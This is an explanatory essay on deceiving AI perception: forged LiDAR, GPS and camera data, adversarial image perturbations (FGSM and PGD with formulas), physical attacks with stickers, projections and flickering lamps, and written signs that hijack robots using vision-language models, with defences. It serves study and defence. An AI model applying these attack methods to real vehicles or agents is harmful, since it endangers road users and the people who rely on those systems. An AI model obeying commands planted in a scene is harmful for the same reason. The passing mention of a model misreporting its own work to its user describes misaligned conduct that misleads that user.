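# Deceiving an AI About What It Perceives: Forged Sensor Data and Adversarial Inputs

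## How does a machine perceive, and what would it mean to deceive it?

An AI system perceives the world only through its inputs. A self-driving car steers using data from its cameras, laser scanners and satellite receiver. A software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, relies on messages, files and the output of other programs. Someone who can falsify these inputs, or predict how the system will misread genuine ones, can make it act on a wrong picture of the world. Researchers have used both methods, on the laser scanners of self-driving cars and on programs that label photographs. Criminals and armies have obvious reasons to try, as do AI developers, who stage situations to see how their own models behave.

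How easily a machine can be deceived depends on how it turns sensor data into action. A car approaching a stop sign is a convenient example of the whole process.

### From the scene to the brake

The *scene* is the part of the world that a sensor points at, which here is a stretch of road, a junction and a red octagonal plate on a post. *Measurements* are the numbers the sensors output, before any model interprets them. The *interpretation* is what the car's software concludes from those numbers, such as "stop sign, 30 metres ahead". The action follows from the interpretation, and here the car should stop at the line. An attacker can interfere at more than one point in this process.

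A camera records an image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel in the grid holds three integers between 0 and 255, for the red, green and blue light that arrived there. A picture of 800 by 600 pixels therefore contains 1.44 million integers, an example Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give their Stanford students in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*. In a picture of a sign, no integer in the grid is labelled "sign", and all of them can change when the camera moves a little, even though the sign stays the same. The grid is also coarse, because an image that stores 8 bits per pixel discards any difference in brightness finer than 1/255 of the range, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

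LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance. The instrument fires laser pulses in many directions and times the reflections. Because the speed of light is constant, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, explain, the delay gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something about 30 metres away, and an error of one nanosecond would change the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Each reflection becomes one point with three coordinates and an intensity, and together the points form a *point cloud*, a rough three-dimensional model of the surroundings. Traffic signs have a coating that sends light back towards its source, so the stop sign appears in the cloud as a small, flat, unusually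 bright patch.

Satellite positioning also relies on the travel time of a signal, but the signal goes only one way. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time of sending. The receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the result by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, as the US government's poster *How GPS Works* explains. The signal takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive from a satellite directly overhead, some 20,200 kilometres up. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. Because it isn't, the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out its clock error along with its position. *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, from the US standards agency NIST, puts the accuracy at 4.9 metres, which is enough to find the right junction but not the right lane.

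According to the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), cameras supply most of the meaning (what a sign requires), LiDAR supplies geometry, and satellite positioning, with motion sensors and stored maps, keeps everything aligned. Real vehicles differ considerably in how closely they follow this division. The small robot car in the *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) relies on one camera that also records depth. Separate programs look for lanes, signs and crosswalks in its images thirty times a second and pass their results to the controller. The system in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) relies mainly on LiDAR. A neural network finds vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the point cloud, a tracker follows each of them, and a grid records which space is free so that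 later software can check a planned path for collisions. The system takes the stop line for traffic signals from a map. A forged camera image would presumably do much more harm to the robot than to the LiDAR-centred car.

Recognising the sign does not determine how the car should respond either, because the sign might belong to a side road. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines camera images with LiDAR reflections and gives the planning software further estimates, including how much of the sign is hidden, whether it is readable, and whether it is relevant to the road the car is on.

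### From pixels to a label

For traffic signs, a neural network usually performs the step from measurement to interpretation. It is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. A network used as a *classifier* takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class, such as stop sign, speed limit or no entry, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Nobody knows how to write down suitable weights by hand, so engineers collect labelled pictures and have a computer adjust the weights until the scores fit the labels. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million images for this purpose, in 454 categories of sign.

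Li and colleagues show the arithmetic on a picture with only four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, then adds the results and a constant of 1.1 to get a "cat" score of −96.8. Other weights and constants give 437.9 for "dog" and about 61 for "ship", so the classifier's output is "dog". A modern network chains many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps between them, but it is still a function from pixels to scores.

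Training requires a measure of how wrong the network's scores are, called the *loss*. Suppose a network gives the right class a score of 3.2 and two wrong classes 5.1 and −1.7. The standard softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The right class gets 0.13, and the wrong ones get 0.87 and almost zero. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the right class's probability, here −ln(0.13) = 2.04. The loss is zero if the network gives the right class a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if it gives ten classes equal probabilities.

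The *gradient* measures how the loss responds to small changes. In their next lecture, *Regularization and Optimization*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) raise one weight, a number inside the calculation that training adjusts, by 0.0001. The loss falls from 1.25347 to 1.25322. Dividing the change in the loss by 0.0001 gives −2.5, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The same method works for a pixel. Repeating it for every pixel value in the image produces a list of rates, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign of each entry shows whether a slightly higher pixel value would make the network more or less wrong, and its size shows by how much.

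In the four-pixel classifier, each score's sensitivity to a pixel is its weight for that pixel. Raising the last pixel from 2 to 3 raises the "cat" score by 2.0 but leaves the "dog" score unchanged, because its weight for that pixel is zero. In a deep network the sensitivities differ from image to image, so one has to compute them for each one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this for the score of a class and used the result to find the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most. It used them for a harmless purpose, to locate the object in the picture, since such pixels tend to lie on it. Textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teach the method under the name "saliency maps".

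Finding the gradient by nudging 1.44 million numbers one at a time would take 1.44 million runs of the network. Backpropagation, the procedure already used in training, computes the whole gradient with only a few times the computation of a single run, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that this also holds for the gradient with respect to the input. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore find, with little computation, which changes to a picture would most increase its error.

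### Messages, files and tool results

A language model or software agent receives messages, files, images and *tool results*, the text returned when it runs a search, opens a web page or executes a command. Software turns these inputs into numbers before the model processes them, and the same chain leads from scene to action. Suppose an agent releases goods once a customer has paid. The scene is the state of the bank's records, and the measurement is the tool result, a line of text with a balance in it. The agent concludes that the money has arrived and ships the goods. The car's camera receives light from a real plate, but the agent receives only what another program has written, so whoever controls that program controls everything the agent can find out about the account.

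### What counts as deceiving a machine

Philosophers have mostly defined deception with people in mind. The traditional definition, which James Edwin Mahon sets out in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), is that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. It fits machines better than the definition of lying does. Lying requires a statement to someone the speaker takes to be a person, and Mahon lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among those one cannot lie to. Deception doesn't require a statement, since one can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday, and the victim can be anything capable of having beliefs.

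A car may not have beliefs in the full sense, but it can interpret its inputs as showing a stop sign ahead, brake because of that interpretation, and be wrong. "Belief" here means only an interpretation of this kind. Deceiving a system means deliberately causing it, through its inputs, to hold a false belief. The motive doesn't matter, so a developer's test can be a deception just as a saboteur's attack can. An attempt that leaves the system with a true belief is not a deception.

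The words "through its inputs" reflect some philosophers' condition that the false belief must rest on evidence the deceiver planted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making a man believe in vampires by writing a bogus book about them for him to read is deception, but producing the same belief by operating on his brain is not. By the same reasoning, an engineer who rewrites a network's weights so that it misses every stop sign has not deceived it. A faint speckle that means nothing to a person but changes a classifier's answer is a harder case, because it seems more like the surgery than the book. It counts as deception here because it arrives by the same route as genuine data.

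If snow covers the sign and the car drives on, the car is mistaken, but no one has deceived it. The distinction matters in practice because an adversary searches for an arrangement that makes the car fail, while accidental errors happen only when such an arrangement arises by chance. The car's error rate on ordinary roads is therefore a poor guide to its error rate under attack.

Uncertainty differs from both because it involves no false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from being sure that it is Riga. A bright light that washes out the camera's picture deprives the car of information, and the car can slow down if its software detects the loss. Some philosophers count hiding the truth as deception, but a narrower definition that requires a false belief is more helpful here. Hiding a sign still counts if it leads the car to conclude that there is no sign, since that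 belief is false. AI systems that deceive people, such as a model that misreports its own work to its user, are a separate subject.

### What "sufficiently capable" could mean

The claim that a sufficiently capable AI could not be fooled for long has at least three meanings, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

It may mean *better at recognition*, where progress is easy to document. Lazar and colleagues report an object miss ratio of 0.49% over 221,068 test sequences, on a dataset covering more than 60 countries. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark tests models on signs from unfamiliar regions, rare signs, unclear images, and recognition aided by written descriptions. But these difficulties arise naturally, so strong results on them don't show how a model would perform against someone trying to make it fail.

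Better perception may mean better reasoning about evidence. Suppose the camera image contains a perfect stop sign, but the map has no junction at this spot, the LiDAR shows no reflective plate, and the cars in front are not slowing down. Sharper recognition would only raise the car's confidence in the sign. The car needs a way to weigh the image against the other evidence and to consider that the image might be false.

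Or it may mean *better able to test the world by acting*. The car can slow down and look again from a few metres further on, where a real plate will have shifted against its background in a predictable way. The agent can query the bank by another route. Such tests take time, and at 50 kilometres an hour the car covers its 30 metres in just over two seconds. They also require a channel that the deceiver does not control. A language model may reason very well about evidence and still lack such a channel, if the deceiver controls the one program that supplies all its tool results.

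How far can someone falsify an AI system's picture of the world, either by forging its measurements or by exploiting how it interprets genuine ones? How much of this can the system detect? Does greater capability of any kind protect it, and could someone still deceive a system far more capable than any that exists today?

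## How does manipulating a sensor differ from manipulating the interpretation of its data?

A car may brake for a nonexistent stop sign because someone forged the camera's output or because its software misread an accurate image of something else. The two problems need different remedies, and they also differ in whether more capable software would have kept the car safe.

### The chain in symbols

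Let w stand for the scene, m for the measurement and p for the interpretation. A sensor s turns the scene into a measurement, and a model f turns the measurement into an interpretation:

m = s(w)

p = f(m)

For the car at the junction, p is "stop sign, 30 metres ahead". A deceiver wants p to be false of w.

In a real machine, the measurement travels from the sensor to the model over a cable or a network, and it can change on the way. Many systems also store information from earlier moments, such as a map or a list of signs already recognised, so p depends on this stored information as well as on m. A deceiver therefore has five places to intervene: the scene, the sensor, the link between sensor and model, the interpretation, and the system's memory.

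Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tried three of these on small robot cars. Each car has one camera. Software crops every picture to its lower half and shrinks it, and a neural network outputs the point on the road that the car should steer towards. They changed the scene by projecting false lane lines onto the track five seconds into a run. The camera accurately recorded the light on the floor. They attacked the link by putting a small program between the camera and the cropping step that could add noise, blur the picture or replace it with a synthetic one. The camera still worked, but the network no longer received its true output. They attacked the interpretation by using the network's gradient, without altering the network, to find small changes to the pixels that would make it steer wrongly.

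They also overrode the steering commands after the network had produced them. That isn't deception in the sense used here, because the car has no false belief if the network correctly detects that the road bends right and the wheels turn left anyway.

Some attacks target the sensor itself, such as a microphone. A microphone is designed to record sounds between 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, but suitably modulated, inaudible ultrasound makes it output a recording of a voice. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collect many such cases in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey).

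Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that commercial cars commonly store a recognised sign and its location until they have driven past it. One false detection can therefore persist even if the car reads every later image correctly. Suppose a car has five chances to recognise a sign, and an attack has an independent one-half chance of working each time. To make the car register a false sign, the attacker needs only one success, which has a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, but to hide a real sign the attacker must succeed all five times, which has a probability of about 3%. Robots that plan with a language model have a text memory, which *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists among the routes by which an attacker's words can reach the planner.

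### The perfect-interpreter test

Attacks that enter at the same point can succeed for different reasons. Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic pictures and small pixel changes both entered through software between the camera and the network. A synthetic picture of a bend could mislead any network, however good, whereas the pixel changes worked because of how one particular network turns pixels into steering.

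To tell the two apart, we can imagine replacing f with a perfect interpreter, which draws every conclusion its data support and no others. If the same data would still mislead it, the fault lies before interpretation, and better interpretation of that data alone cannot fix it. If not, a better interpreter than f would avoid the deception.

Suppose a forger makes the camera on an empty road, w, output exactly what it would output on a road with a stop sign, w\*. If s is the original sensor and s′ the manipulated one, then s′(w) = s(w\*). A function has only one output for each input, so f(s′(w)) = f(s(w\*)) for every possible interpreter f. An interpreter that correctly reports the real sign must therefore wrongly report the forged one. It could avoid the false belief by withholding judgement in both cases, but then it would not report genuine signs either.

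Few forgeries would fool a perfect interpreter. If a forged point cloud contains points that no solid object could produce, such an interpreter would notice, and would lose information about the road without acquiring a false belief. The test therefore places the fault before interpretation only if the data are false in a way that cannot be detected from the data alone.

The answer also depends on how much data the interpreter has. A second sensor, or a picture taken a moment later, may provide what the first picture lacked. Similarly, a perfect interpreter could discard a false memory of a sign only if it had other data to compare it with, such as fresh pictures of the same spot.

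### Where researchers draw the line

Security researchers draw much the same boundary without the thought experiment. Xiao and colleagues say that each sensor has an intended mapping from physical signals to measurements. They define a sensor vulnerability by the unintended mappings that exist alongside it, which they call "out-of-band", such as the one from ultrasound to recorded speech. Their survey excludes physical adversarial examples because these do not exploit a weakness of the sensor. Wang and colleagues study patches and posters on traffic signs, which they describe as a vulnerability of the AI algorithm. They assign the spoofing and jamming of cameras, LiDAR and radar to the sensor level.

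These boundaries do not match the test exactly. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), explains that a counterfeit satellite signal has to match the genuine ones in frequency, phase and timing. A receiver that accepts it is responding to the kind of signal it was built for, so "out-of-band" is an awkward description. Even a perfect interpreter would be misled if it had only the receiver's output.

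Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, instead class both a sticker on a sign and a forged laser return as "input-level" attacks, because both take effect before the software processes the data. They put 41 of the 48 studies they reviewed in this class. In a separate column, they distinguish attacks through physical objects from attacks through the sensor. The input-level class helps an engineer decide where to install a check. It is much less useful for predicting whether a better model would help, because it combines attacks that a better model could defeat with attacks that it could not.

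### Hard cases

A few stickers on a stop sign can make a classifier output "speed limit". The camera's picture is accurate and clear enough for a person to recognize a stop sign with stickers on it, so the fault lies in the interpretation. But if a sticker covers the whole face of the sign and exactly copies a genuine speed-limit sign, even a perfect interpreter of the picture would read it as one. In that case, the attacker has used the same materials to stage a scene.

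In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober put a wall across a road, painted with a picture of the road continuing. ZME Science reported that a Tesla that relied on cameras drove through it at 40 miles an hour, while a second car with LiDAR stopped. The video is weak evidence about Tesla's software. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) adds criticisms from The Verge that Rober used several takes and that Autopilot, the driver-assistance system, appears to have been off for parts of the test.

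It is still a good case for the test, because commentators disagreed about where the fault lay. George blamed the camera-only approach. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes a failure to interpret the environment correctly. Which is right depends on how much of the data one considers. A single picture taken from the spot the painter had in mind could match a picture of open road pixel for pixel, and then no interpreter could tell them apart. But the car was moving, and as a car approaches a flat wall, everything painted on it appears to grow at the same rate, whereas on a real road the nearby asphalt moves past quickly and the horizon hardly changes. A perfect interpreter would notice this in the full video, so the OECD's description seems better for the approach as a whole. LiDAR makes the problem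 easier because it measures the distance to the wall directly.

Projecting a pedestrian onto a road mostly manipulates how a car interprets its camera data, though it resembles forging the data. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla brake by projecting a picture of a person onto the road. They then built a checker that uses only the camera's picture to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. It separated phantoms from real objects with a true positive rate of 0.994 and no false positives. The picture evidently contained enough information for a better interpreter to tell that the pedestrian was flat. However, Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's software follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for what the camera detects even when radar and ultrasound detect nothing. If so, the car may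 have braked more out of caution than because it mistook the projection for a person.

Reflections seem at first to take the matter out of the interpreter's hands. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, placed a sheet of glass at 45 degrees between a face and a phone's camera, so that the glass reflected a second face from a tablet into the lens. (The first face was also a picture, on a laptop screen, to make the experiment repeatable.) With R as the share of light that the glass reflects, here about 9%, the camera records

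(1 − R) × first face + R × second face

They argue that a standard two-dimensional camera cannot distinguish a reflected image from a direct source of light. That is true of a single ray, which carries no trace of having been reflected, but not necessarily of the whole picture, which contains two blended faces. They themselves say that a human observer may find the attacker blurry or obscured by a reflection, so a perfect interpreter might well suspect that glass was used.

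The test is hardest to apply to a written sign that a robot obeys as a command. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied drones and cars that use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together. In one example, a driving system rightly stopped for pedestrians although someone was holding up a sign with the word "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system drove on. It had not misread anything. A perfect interpreter would conclude that someone is holding up the sign and that people are crossing the road, and would see no reason to move. So the fault occurs after the measurement, when the system treats words in the scene as an order from someone entitled to give one. It is unclear whether the system also had a false belief. If it simply obeyed, Burbano and colleagues' term "hijacking" is more accurate than "deception".

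A robot also can't solve the problem by ignoring all writing. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm running OpenAI's older model GPT-4o had to put a toy rabbit in a box. It went ahead despite a handwritten note warning that the paint was wet. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". A perfect interpreter would have heeded the note and ignored the artwork. But if the note had been false, even a perfect interpreter might have believed it, as a sensible person would.

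### A mixed case: stripes from a flickering lamp

Some attacks both falsify the measurement and exploit the interpretation. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) made a classifier mistake a coffee mug for perfume by changing only the light in the room.

They relied on the *rolling shutter* found in most consumer cameras, which starts exposing each row of the image slightly later than the row above. On the phone they used, the delay was about 10 microseconds per row, so a picture of 3,024 rows took some 30 milliseconds. If the light changes during that time, different rows record different light. A lamp that flickers fast enough looks steady to people in the room but leaves coloured stripes across the photograph.

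Let L(t) be the lamp's brightness at time t, from 0 to 1. Row y starts its exposure at time t_y and collects light for a period tₑ. Its average share of the lamp's light is

g(y) = (1/tₑ) × ∫ L(t) dt, from t_y to t_y + tₑ

and the pixel at column x in that row has the value

i(x, y) = A(x, y) + S(x, y) × g(y)

A is the picture under the room's ordinary light alone, and S is the picture under the lamp alone at full strength. Both show an ordinary mug. The stripes come entirely from g, which varies from row to row. They are coloured because red, green and blue each have their own g.

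To choose how the lamp's brightness should vary over time, Sayles and colleagues modelled the whole process, from lamp through camera to classifier, as one differentiable calculation. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and adjusted the lamp's brightness to minimise the classifier's loss for the answer they wanted. An attacker cannot know at which point of the flicker the camera will start, and a different start shifts every stripe up or down the picture, so they optimised the average result over random starting points, viewpoints and colour errors.

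Stripes give an attacker only crude control over the picture, and they could not produce every wrong answer. In simulation the classifier mistook the mug for perfume 99% of the time, but it mistook a rifle for binoculars only 35% of the time, even though binoculars were among the easier targets for a rifle. With real lamps and a real mug, the attack succeeded in 84% of 167 pictures at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72% of 194 pictures at 1/750. It stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 because of the row delay. An exposure of 1/2000 of a second lasts as long as the camera takes to move down 50 rows, so narrow stripes survive. At 1/250 it lasts for 400 rows, more than an eighth of the picture, and the stripes blur together. Bright room light also weakened the attack, by making A large compared with S.

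A single attack can cause some errors that originate in the sensor and others that originate in the interpretation, so the test of what a perfect interpreter would conclude applies to one belief at a time. The striped photograph shows stripes that the mug doesn't have, and a perfect interpreter that knew nothing about the shutter might conclude that someone had painted them on. That error would originate in the sensor, which turned a change over time into a pattern in space. But the interpreter would still recognise a mug, as people do when they look at the photograph, so mistaking it for perfume is the classifier's own error.

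This also explains why the study is hard to classify. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, lists it under manipulation of the imaging device, while Sayles and colleagues describe an attacker who can change only how the object looks. The attack would fail if the camera exposed all its rows at once, because it would then record no stripes, or if the classifier could recognise striped mugs. Xiao and colleagues include a camera that randomises its shutter sequence in their list of defences.

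There is reason to expect more attacks that manipulate both a sensor and the interpretation of its data. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of noise, so a crude false signal often fails to change their output, and attackers respond by tuning the signal to the network. This tuning is harder on the road. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a lamp near a traffic sign that has to produce the same wrong answer in many consecutive frames. If its flicker does not match the frequency of the camera's shutter, the stripes move across the sign from one frame to the next.

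### Illusion and hallucination

Philosophers of perception draw a similar distinction between illusion and hallucination. In an *illusion*, a person perceives a real object, but it appears other than it is, as a straight stick looks bent in water. In a *hallucination*, a person seems to perceive an object when none is there. (The word has a separate use for language models that make up facts.) A classifier's labeling a stop sign "speed limit" is much like an illusion. If a car detects another vehicle on an empty road because someone has forged its LiDAR returns, the error is closer to a hallucination. One might conclude that attacks on interpretation cause illusions and attacks on sensors cause hallucinations.

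The parallel fails because philosophers separate illusions from hallucinations by whether an object is present, while the perfect-interpreter test separates errors by where they arose. A straight stick in water looks bent because the water bends the light before it reaches the eye. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, although the eye receives good information about their lengths. Both are illusions, but only the second is a fault of interpretation. Hallucinations don't correspond to sensor attacks either. A classifier that finds a stop sign in a printed pattern of meaningless colours reports an object that isn't there, though its camera may be working perfectly.

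The causes also differ, since human hallucinations usually originate inside the person, from a fever or a drug, whereas a forged LiDAR return is real laser light that the sensor received. Neither word covers the disappearance of a real object. Zhang and colleagues describe how an attacker can use a laser to overwrite genuine returns, so that an obstacle vanishes from the point cloud. The car then treats the road as clear, without having detected any object that isn't there.

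## How can a tiny change to an image alter what a vision model sees?

A classifier that correctly labels a photograph can mislabel it after pixel changes that people would not notice. Random changes of that size seldom alter the label, so an attacker has to search for ones that do. The search is easy with a copy of the network, because backpropagation gives the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the output.

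### The definition

Let x be a picture, written as a list of n values between 0 and 1 (each pixel integer divided by 255), and let y be its correct label. Suppose the classifier f gets it right, so that f(x) = y. An *adversarial example* is a picture x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the *perturbation*, a list of n changes, one for each value in the picture. Its size is ‖δ‖, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest size the attacker may use. Every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a picture. The budget matters because a wrong answer would be trivial if the new picture did not resemble the old one, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) remarks. The requirement that f(x) = y, which also appears in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), excludes pictures that the model already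 gets wrong.

This attack is *untargeted*, since any wrong answer counts as success. A *targeted* attack must produce one particular wrong answer t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. An untargeted attack is enough to make a car miss a stop sign, but making the car read the sign as "speed limit 80" takes a targeted one.

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with several *norms*. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm (not strictly a norm) is the number of values that change, regardless of how much.

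An L∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change each of a pixel's three integer color values by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, and the attacker may alter all of them. An L2 limit can also allow large changes to a few pixels. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12.2, while turning a 7 by 7 pixel square from black to white gives about 12.1, and people would see the square at once.

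No norm matches human vision very well. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can be a very large change in L∞, but hardly anyone would notice it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call fuller measures of visual similarity an important direction for research. They also point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which defeats any classifier because nothing of the object remains in the image. When the limit is 8/255, people still recognise the object easily, so the error lies in how the model interprets the image.

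### Many small changes that add up

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single linear score, like the one for "cat" in the four-pixel classifier. With w for the weights, a perturbation changes that score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every value with a positive weight and decreases every value with a negative one, each by the full ε. In symbols, δ = ε × sign(w). Every term is then positive, and Goodfellow and colleagues show that the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights.

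Suppose that the picture has 150,528 values, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that ε is 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. One change moves the score by only 0.00004. All of them together move it by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical remainder grows only with the square root of the number of tosses:

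√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The aligned changes are therefore 388 times as effective as the random ones, and 388 is the square root of 150,528. In a picture with four values the ratio would be only 2. (Real weights differ in size, which lowers the ratio somewhat.)

If a classifier with two classes gives the right one a probability of 99%, raising the other class's score by 5.9 cuts that probability to about 21%. The random changes would leave it at about 99%.

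Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25. They also found that training with random noise gave little protection. A neural network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training.

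### The first attacks on neural networks

Researchers had studied hostile inputs to classifiers since at least 2004, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues largely began the work on deep networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network output that label. They could not solve this exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the change's size and the network's loss for the wrong label.

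The method reliably found perturbations too faint to see. In the best-known examples, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified altered pictures of several different objects as "ostrich". On handwritten digits, the networks misclassified every adversarial example, but they still classified about half the images correctly under random noise so strong that people could barely read the digits.

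L-BFGS was slow, however. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). They assumed that close to a given picture the loss L behaves almost like a linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation then follows from the linear case:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss for the correct label. The attacker keeps only the signs of its entries, then moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

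With ε = 0.25, this one step gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A more elaborate network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. Both values of ε are large. The one used on MNIST is about eight times 8/255, and the one used on CIFAR-10 is about three times 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the MNIST value is reasonable because the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily.

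Their most famous example used a far smaller budget, 0.007, and made GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, label a panda as a gibbon. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the photograph. It existed only in the more precise numbers fed to the network, and saving the panda as an ordinary image file would presumably have erased it. This hardly affects what the example shows about networks, but an attacker who has to send a file needs a somewhat larger change.

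A single step also gains little from a larger perturbation limit, ε. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites ImageNet results in which FGSM caused an error rate of about 63–69% for every ε from 2/255 to 32/255, so making ε sixteen times larger added at most six percentage points. This is probably because the gradient describes the network only near the original picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path to an FGSM example crosses many regions in which the network behaves differently.

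### Many small steps

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) deals with this by taking short steps and calculating a new gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the length of a step. The projection, Π, puts any value that has gone beyond the budget back at its limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget.

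Suppose a pixel value is 120, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. A random start might put the value at 117. If its gradient stays positive, the first five steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. By then the other 150,527 values have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative. If so, the seventh step lowers it to 126. FGSM would have moved it from 120 to 128 in its only step.

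For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label t and subtracts the step, so that the loss falls:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, t)))

PGD might still miss the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and the method climbs whichever is nearest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on each of a few images from 100,000 random starting points. The peaks were far apart but had very similar heights. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those attacks too.

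They then trained networks to do so. Before each adjustment of the weights, PGD altered the training pictures to make the loss as large as it could, and the adjustment reduced the loss on those altered pictures. In symbols, with θ for the weights, the aim is

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the largest network they trained in this way had the following accuracy:

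| Attack | Network used to design the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second network trained in the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on ordinary pictures | 86.0% |

The 45.8% is the network's *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It is an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 95.2% for the same kind of network trained only on ordinary ones. The digits were much easier to protect. With ε = 0.3, a network trained against PGD still classified 89.3% of MNIST correctly under 100-step attacks from 20 starting points, whereas FGSM alone had cut an ordinary network's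 accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### Attacking a model through a substitute

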